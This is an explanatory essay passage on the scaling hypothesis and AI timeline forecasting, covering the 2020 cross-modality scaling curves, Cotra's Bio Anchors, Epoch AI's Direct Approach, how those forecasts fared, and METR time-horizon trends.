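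AI progressed more in the year after that interview than talk of an exhausted recipe might suggest. But Sutskever had predicted a return to research, not a halt in progress. A new proof doesn't show how much new research contributed to the system that found it. His diagnosis would look weaker if developers published evidence that they had produced such a result only by scaling up existing methods.

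Sara Hooker, formerly head of research at the AI company Cohere, goes further in her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, arguing that the link between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with about a twentieth of the parameters. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a blog post on her essay, she found a systematic trend of this kind in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. Hooker credits techniques that need little extra training compute, including teaching models to follow instructions, letting them reason in writing, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs.

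The examples show convincingly that parameter count is a poor guide to ability. They are weaker evidence that compute is a poor guide, because an 8-billion-parameter model that processes 22 times as many tokens as a 176-billion-parameter model uses the same amount of compute. Distillation also requires someone to train the larger model first. And when a new small model outperforms an old large one, a new large one might still be better. Gwern Branwen's *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* adds that scaling always had diminishing returns, so pointing them out is a criticism only if results fall below the known power laws. Hooker's comparisons don't measure whether they do.

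Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to large models, and Kahn (2026) reports in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* that Hooker has co-founded a company that is betting on smaller models.

Most systems don't improve smoothly when someone enlarges them, which is a further difficulty for any claim about scale alone. The objective must keep rewarding better models, the data must contain patterns at many levels of difficulty, the network must be able to represent them, and the training algorithm and hardware must stay stable as everything grows. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale a Transformer with an older training algorithm once they processed more than 128 examples at a time. Khatri and colleagues saw some RL methods become unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours. Smooth curves appear only after researchers have solved such problems,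 and larger systems keep producing new ones. Discovering which details matter takes research, even if a supporter of the strong hypothesis calls this work engineering.

### What "scale alone" allows

The record fits the scaling hypothesis well or badly depending on which of these ingredients count as scale.

| What counts as scale | How well it fits the record | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
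| Larger networks, more of the same data, next-token prediction only | Poorly: leading developers added much else | Pretraining gains that stop well short of general capability |
| The above, with better-chosen data | Better, but it omits reasoning models | Skills that stay missing whatever text a model learns from |
| The above, with RL and longer answers | Well | RL that reaches a ceiling, or fails to carry over to new tasks, however large and varied it is |
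| Any scalable objective, any data and any fix for instability | Almost perfectly | Only an ability that requires a plainly different kind of system |

Even the narrowest version of the claim, that scaling up pretraining alone could produce today's abilities, is not strictly refuted. Developers added reinforcement learning (RL) because it worked and was cheap, and pretraining alone might have reached the same abilities at enormously greater expense. But today's systems are not evidence that it could have, because they were also trained with RL.

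The broader versions have some claim to be the original idea rather than a later revision to include rewards. RL is older than the scaling hypothesis, Amodei says he included it in 2017, and Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes simple learning algorithms applied to "diverse experiences", which covers more than text prediction. But a list this wide also lets defenders explain away many possible failures. They could blame a stall in pretraining on the wrong objective, or a stall in RL on tasks that were too narrow.

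In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) make a related complaint. They argue that the claim that loss follows a power law is testable but uninteresting by itself. The important claim, that new cognitive abilities will emerge as loss falls, is in their view untestable because its supporters don't say which abilities will appear or when. Forecasts for particular benchmarks partly answer this, though mostly for skills that models have already begun to learn. Specific predictions are even more necessary if the hypothesis permits new objectives and new data, because its supporters then have more ways to explain a failed prediction.

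The 2020 curves cover only prediction, so they also support the broader versions of the claim less than the narrow one. The evidence that performance improves with more RL and longer reasoning is separate and much more recent, and its curves have a different form.

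## How much weight did forecasters give this evidence?

The 2020 curves gave forecasters only part of what they needed to predict when AI will become generally capable, because the curves show how prediction error falls with scale but not which abilities appear at a given level of error. Some forecasters said how far the cross-modality study had changed their minds. Others mentioned it but took their numbers from elsewhere, so readers have to infer its influence on them from the parameters they chose.

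### Two early opinions

The Alignment Newsletter published two opinions on the study soon after it appeared. Asya Bergal, who summarised it there, concluded that most generative models probably follow smooth power laws, whatever kind of data they generate. She was surprised that the best model size grew with compute at the same rate in every modality, which suggested to her that something more fundamental was going on. That shared rate later turned out to be due in large part to shared methods, so part of what impressed her has not held up, though the smooth curves have.

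Bergal was much less confident about abilities. She thought the most important open question was how loss translates into performance on useful tasks. She was "very unsure" that any generative model for which data then existed would have transformative effects, even with 100,000 times more compute. GPT-4 used roughly 70 times more compute than GPT-3, an increase of less than two of those five orders of magnitude. In the same issue, she contrasted the study's domains, where data is practically unlimited, with real-world robotics, where progress still depended on algorithms that learn from fewer examples.

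Rohin Shah, who edits the newsletter, was struck by how well the curves fitted, including the one for mathematics, which intuitively requires reasoning. He took this as a sign that ability rises smoothly even on such tasks, and that "reasoning" is just a name for a certain level of ability. He argued that if reasoning meant running a procedure that provably always gives the right answer, people wouldn't reason either. He accepted that the models had not yet reached the level people would call reasoning and that performance might jump when they did, but wrote that he "just wouldn't bet on it."

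Shah's opinion is a clear example of the study changing a forecaster's expectations, but it relies heavily on one experiment with template-generated questions. AI systems passed the level he was waiting for when they produced the proofs of 2026. They used reinforcement learning and long written reasoning to get there, so we can't tell whether the scaling measured in 2020 would have been enough on its own.

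### Where is human level on the curve?

Henighan and colleagues did not mark human performance on their curves. In the online discussion where Gwern Branwen assessed the study, another participant asked where human performance would fall on each curve. The reasoning was that a model might need to be as capable as a person to predict internet text as well as a person does. If so, a forecaster could extend the curve to the human score to estimate how much compute a model would need to reach it.

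A second participant doubted that the two levels would coincide. A model could match people at predicting text and still be like an articulate amnesiac, unable to plan over long periods, manage its own thinking or discover new kinds of action. This participant thought two or perhaps three more breakthroughs would still be needed. The first participant replied that a good enough predictor might be easy to retrain as an agent, or to combine with a search program that looks ahead. Finding where human level fell on the curve would not have settled their disagreement, which closely resembles the one between the strong and weak scaling hypotheses.

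For text, at least, researchers have roughly measured human performance. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) used ordinary web text to measure how often people's first guess was right and, in a separate experiment, to estimate their perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. People did consistently worse than relatively small language models in both experiments. The paper also cites a study by Goldstein and colleagues in which the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-2.

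Earlier claims that humans predict text better than language models rested on weak evidence. OpenAI had put human perplexity at about 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a single word from a long passage, compared with 3 for GPT-3. OpenAI cited no source for the human figure, and guessing one carefully selected word is a much narrower task than predicting ordinary text.

These results count against Branwen's estimate that matching people would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, because he assumed that GPT-3 predicted text worse than people do. They also rule out human-level text prediction as a milestone for general capability, because small models passed it while remaining far less capable than people at most tasks.

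These points are weaker evidence against the idea that very good prediction requires skill. A physicist writing a paper knows what the next sentence will say, but a reader has to guess, so predicting the paper well can be harder than writing it. A model may need to be far better than people at prediction before it can write as well as they do, so a forecaster who uses loss needs a different threshold.

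### From loss to test scores

Lukas Finnveden avoided the problem by forecasting test scores. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, he noted that nobody could read scores on useful tasks directly off the scaling laws in either OpenAI paper. He took these steps instead:

1. Collect the results of the eight GPT-3 models of different sizes, in eleven categories of test.
2. Rescale each score so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1.
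3. Plot the scores against each model's loss on text.
4. Use the scaling laws for text to forecast the loss of larger models, and read off the scores.

Most categories improved at surprisingly similar rates. Arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed flat and then rose quickly. On ANLI, whose questions people had written to fool language models, only the largest GPT-3 model was beginning to improve. Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves to the other categories, and expected actual performance to fall between the two. He thought many of the tests would probably remain unsolved after the next hundredfold increase in compute, so the most important predictions came from the least certain part of the graph.

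His best guess was that a language model that did nearly perfectly on all the tests would still be a lot worse than people at many important tasks, and the tests gave little direct evidence about long-term planning or original science. But he thought developers could fairly easily adapt such a model to automate specific jobs, such as customer service, scheduling and routine research assistance.

Finnveden treated other modalities in his forecast mainly as a reserve of training data. The largest public collection of web text held a little under a trillion words. He estimated that transcribing all the speech on YouTube would add only about another trillion, but that learning to predict the pixels could add an enormous amount of data. He expected video to carry less information per byte than text, which might make training on it much less efficient. The scaling laws for other modalities mattered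 to his forecast because they meant that models could train on video if text ran out, but he still based his forecast of abilities on text.

### Biological anchors

The most influential forecast of the period was Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines (2020), usually known as Bio Anchors. It asks how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and when someone could afford it. Its central model works as follows:

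1. Estimate how large a network would have to be to match a person, using the computation done by the human brain as a guide.
2. Use scaling laws to estimate how many training samples a network of that size needs.
3. Multiply by the compute that each sample requires.
4. Forecast when falling prices, rising budgets and better algorithms will make that much compute available.

The third step depends on Cotra's "effective horizon length", the amount of data it takes to tell whether a change to the network has improved it. For GPT-3 this is one token, which Finnveden estimated a person would process in about a quarter of a second. For a task such as learning how to learn, it might take several days of experience to tell, so each sample would require perhaps 100,000 times as much computation.

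Scaling laws mattered most in the second step. Cotra's central estimate was that the data needed grows as model size to the power 0.8, so a network ten times larger needs about 6.3 times as many samples. The Chinchilla study later estimated the exponent at about 1. nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked what this meant for Bio Anchors. The AI researcher Jacob Hilton calculated that if transformative models are 100,000 times larger than existing ones, they would need ten times more compute than Cotra had estimated, which would delay them by a few years.

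The cross-modality study could not have been a published source for Cotra's figure, because she circulated the draft in September 2020, a month before the study came out. Her exponent also doesn't match the study's results. Henighan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.7 in every modality. This implies that data grows only as compute to the power 0.3, which is model size to the power 0.43. The table shows what each exponent implies for a network 100,000 times larger.

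| Source of the exponent | Exponent for data | Extra data | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-modality study | 0.43 | 140 times | 14 million times |
| Cotra's central estimate | 0.8 | 10,000 times | 1 billion times |
| Chinchilla | 1.0 | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

Cotra's figure was off from the Chinchilla result by a factor of 10 in compute. The exponent common to all the modalities would have been off by a factor of about 700, so a forecaster who gave more weight to that similarity would have done worse.

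Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, suggested that Chinchilla should bring transformative AI closer, because it showed developers how to reach the same performance with less compute. nostalgebraist agreed about the real world but pointed out that the correction would make Bio Anchors predict a later date. The model fixes the size of the network in advance, so its forecast depends on when a network that large can be trained, however capable smaller ones become. Cotra had also allowed for a wide range of exponents, including 1 and above, so nostalgebraist thought the correction mattered less than it first seemed.

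### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch AI tried to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI using a threshold based on a model's loss instead of comparisons with the brain. They objected that Cotra's brain-based estimates spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that models like Cotra's make few predictions anyone can check along the way. Their alternative, known as the Direct Approach, assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". Under this assumption, if an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model must be at least as good as the scientist at producing them.

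A model may become competent long before it becomes hard to tell from a person, just as a program can play Go brilliantly in a style that no person would use. The method assumes only that any model that is hard to tell from a person is also competent, so it gives an upper limit on the compute needed.

We can turn loss into a test of this kind by imagining an ideal judge who reads a text one token at a time and knows the probabilities that the human and the model would each give to every token.

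1. The judge starts with even odds on whether a person or the model wrote the text.
2. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. If a person would have written the token with a probability of 0.04 and the model with 0.02, the odds of a human author double.
3. On a logarithmic scale, each multiplication becomes an addition. On human text, the average amount added per token is the KL divergence between person and model, which is the reducible loss.
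4. The judge stops on reaching a chosen level of confidence.

The number of tokens the judge needs is therefore roughly

tokens = ln(odds required) / reducible loss

Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to about 4.6 nats. If the reducible loss is 0.01 nats per token, the judge needs about 460 tokens, or a page of text, to reach those odds. Halving the reducible loss doubles this to 920 tokens.

Real judges don't know the exact probabilities and miss most of the clues. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that these judges update more slowly than the ideal judge by a constant "slowdown" factor. A judge with a slowdown of 50 would need about 23,000 tokens in the same case. The model would therefore pass if it were judged on a scientific paper of 5,600 tokens, the average length that Epoch AI uses, because the paper is shorter than the text the judge needs.

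The last step in Barnett and Besiroglu's method is to find how much compute would bring the reducible loss low enough. They cite the cross-modality study as evidence that power laws fit autoregressive models in many modalities, and present their method as suitable for any task of that kind. But they take every constant in their forecast from the Chinchilla law for text, so the study helps to justify their method but doesn't affect the date they forecast.

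Convergence Analysis, a research group, found the method interesting but hard to understand intuitively, and its sensitivity is the hardest part to appreciate. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) expresses the reducible loss in the Chinchilla law as 1,070 / C^0.154, where C is training compute. The table applies this formula to a model whose 5,600-token papers a judge could only just recognise at odds of 100 to 1. The three slowdown factors are the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile of the range Epoch AI adopted.

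| Judge's slowdown | Reducible loss needed (nats per token) | Training compute needed (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.84 | 0.008 | 2 × 10³³ |
| 53.1 | 0.044 | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| 290 | 0.24 | 5 × 10²³ |

The compute in the first and last rows differs by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The last row is also wrong as a forecast, since Liu estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and GPT-4 did not write papers that experts mistook for a scientist's. The range of slowdown factors came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, because nobody had measured the performance of trained judges.

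Barnett and Besiroglu call their estimate "highly speculative" and warn that the scaling law strictly applies only to the models and data in the Chinchilla study. They are even less certain about the length of text that a model must sustain than about the law. Their method also gave some probability to compute levels that developers had already reached without producing transformative AI. They corrected the results for this, but knew of no principled way to do so. They think the method's main advantage is that researchers can test it, for example by predicting the compute needed to master chess or Go and comparing the prediction with what programs used.

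In his *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere called the approach elegant and recommended publishing it, but disliked several of its assumptions. He argued that a judge who knew about a constant slowdown could correct for it, and thought it more likely that people sometimes take a clue as evidence for the wrong conclusion. He added that a model might write convincingly almost all the time but be exposed by one obvious error, as image generators were by hands. The mathematics also assumes that language is a process whose long-run statistics stay the same, which he suspected might fail for texts that contain new discoveries. He described the result as a conditional forecast of an upper limit.

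The law also includes the number of tokens but not their content. If a developer runs out of scientific papers and adds casual conversation, the average loss may keep falling while the papers the model writes stay just as easy to recognise as machine-written.

Liu tried to measure the slowdown from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Players guessed correctly 60 to 70 per cent of the time, after seeing some 30 to 50 tokens from their partner. That implies they gained between 0.01 and 0.03 nats of evidence per token, while an ideal judge of GPT-4 would have gained about 0.14. The slowdown was therefore between 5 and 14, well below Epoch AI's median of 53.1. This estimate is rough, because the game used several different bots and developers train chatbots to do more than imitate people. Even so, it changes the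 forecast greatly, since lowering the slowdown from 53.1 to 9.84 in the table above raises the compute needed by a factor of more than 50,000.

Liu concluded that a scaled-up GPT able to produce human-quality science papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP, and that the first general AI would almost certainly be a different kind of system. Epoch AI used the same scaling law in an interactive model, which gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 57 per cent chance by 2030 and an 85 per cent chance by 2050.

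The two results differ so much partly because Liu estimated the compute for the whole job assuming fixed methods, while Epoch AI assumed that budgets, chips and algorithms would keep improving. Epoch AI also lowered its compute requirement because the original figure was an upper limit. It multiplied the distance from 10²⁵ operations, in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths, so a requirement of 10³² became 10³⁰. It stressed that the output illustrated what trends imply and did not represent its researchers' overall views.

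Epoch AI's model does include one explicit weight for evidence from another modality, but it applies to algorithmic progress. The best long-run data on such progress came from computer vision, where efficiency had improved by about 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5-fold) a year. The model multiplies this rate by a "domain transfer multiplier", also taken from a staff poll, because progress could be faster or slower in potentially transformative systems. The multiplier's median is about 0.66, so the staff expected progress in those systems to be about a third slower than in vision.

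### How the forecasts fared

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) revisits Cotra's forecast, which had a median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s. Alexander reports that by 2026 most dates under discussion fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and that later dates came mainly from people who expected the existing approach to fail.

He traces most of the error to the growth of effective compute. Tom Davidson had updated Cotra's model in 2023 to include the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which brought the median forward to 2043. John Crox then compared both forecasts with Epoch AI's figures, which draw on data from 2020 to 2025 and on companies' plans. In the table, the expected growth in compute is the expected total divided by the expected gain from algorithms.

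| Growth per year | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Over five years, the expected growth of 3.6 times a year would multiply effective compute by about 600, and the observed growth of 10.7 times a year would multiply it by about 140,000. Alexander describes the required increase as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take nearly 22 years at a constant 3.6 times a year and less than 12 years at a constant 10.7. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030.

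The largest mistake came from extrapolating from a result about image classification. Cotra relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The compute required halved every 16 months, and by 2019 it was about 44 times lower. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers could not optimise directly for a system that did not yet exist. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

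Epoch AI's staff also reduced their vision baseline by a similar adjustment, but the observed growth of 3.0 times a year was faster than even the unreduced baseline. Two groups of forecasters had therefore used progress in vision to estimate algorithmic progress in AI generally, and both estimates were too low. The 2020 scaling curves have the same form across modalities, but they did not imply that algorithms would improve at the same pace in each. The observed figure is also uncertain, because measured algorithmic progress depends on the baseline and scale that researchers choose.

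Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. nostalgebraist mentioned this in passing at the time, in a critique mostly about the falling price of computing. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had two more years of data and also predicted faster algorithmic progress. He thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such quantities instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely.

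Alexander judges the underlying assumption much more favourably. He says the scaling laws have mostly held and that progress can still be measured in effective compute. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that some new paradigm would make Cotra's calculations irrelevant. As of 2026, Alexander sees no shift that large, only a change in trend around 2024, when models began using much more compute to answer each question.

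This is fair evidence that forecasters were right to expect smooth progress. It is weaker evidence for the strong scaling hypothesis, because the largest correction to the forecast was to how much algorithms contributed. Effective compute counts a new idea as a multiplier on compute, so a forecasting model based on it can stay on trend whether the gains come from larger computers or from new ideas. Crox's date of 2030 has not been tested yet. Alexander notes that it matches current opinion, but opinion about AI could be wrong in the same way as the model.

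### From loss to the length of tasks

Forecasters have since turned to measures of skill that aren't based on loss. The best known is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR measures mainly on software tasks. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The time horizon describes what a finished model can do, unlike Cotra's earlier term "horizon length", which described how much data a training process needs to judge a change.

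Alexander wrote in 2026 that models could already do most tasks that take people seconds, were moving through tasks that take hours, and had nearly reached tasks that take a full day. He used this to check Cotra's anchors, and ruled out the assumption that a horizon of seconds would be enough for general AI, since models had passed it without becoming generally capable. He also doubted that a horizon of years was necessary, because people can split most long projects into shorter pieces. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, guessed that AI would begin to seriously speed up its own development once its horizon reached somewhere between a few weeks and a few months.

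This makes a forecast easy to calculate. Going from a working day of 8 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 4.4 doublings, or about two and a half years if the horizon doubles every seven months and about a year and a half if it doubles every four. It is harder to choose a starting point, because the trend steepened around 2024, and to know whether a horizon measured on well-defined software tasks corresponds to the same length of work in an ordinary job. Alexander similarly says that the AI Futures Project's estimate might appear as a very different number on METR's graph. The project revises its dates as results come in, and Kokotajlo, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reminded readers that it had promised to move them in both directions.

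Forecasts based on time horizons don't explicitly use the cross-modality curves. They extrapolate the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which already includes any gains from reinforcement learning, better data and longer answers. The curves influence these forecasts indirectly, if at all. Forecasters who expect the trend to continue often do so because they expect compute to keep growing and to keep bringing improvement, and the 2020 studies helped make that expectation respectable.

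### What surveyed researchers thought

Researchers outside the forecasting community were more sceptical of scale. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in 2025, about three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. This question is close to the strong scaling hypothesis itself, so the answers are more relevant here than most survey forecasts of when general AI will arrive.

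The survey result is still hard to compare with the forecasts. A respondent who expected general AI by 2030 through one or two new ideas would have answered "unlikely", as would one who expected it in 2100. The answer also depends on whether a respondent counted reinforcement learning among "current approaches". The survey came before AI systems began to settle famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, and some respondents may have changed their minds since.

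The survey also had no question about how researchers weighed the cross-modality evidence. Their doubts could mean that they thought the curves were wrong, or that they accepted every curve but were unsure, as Bergal was in 2020, about the link between loss and useful abilities.
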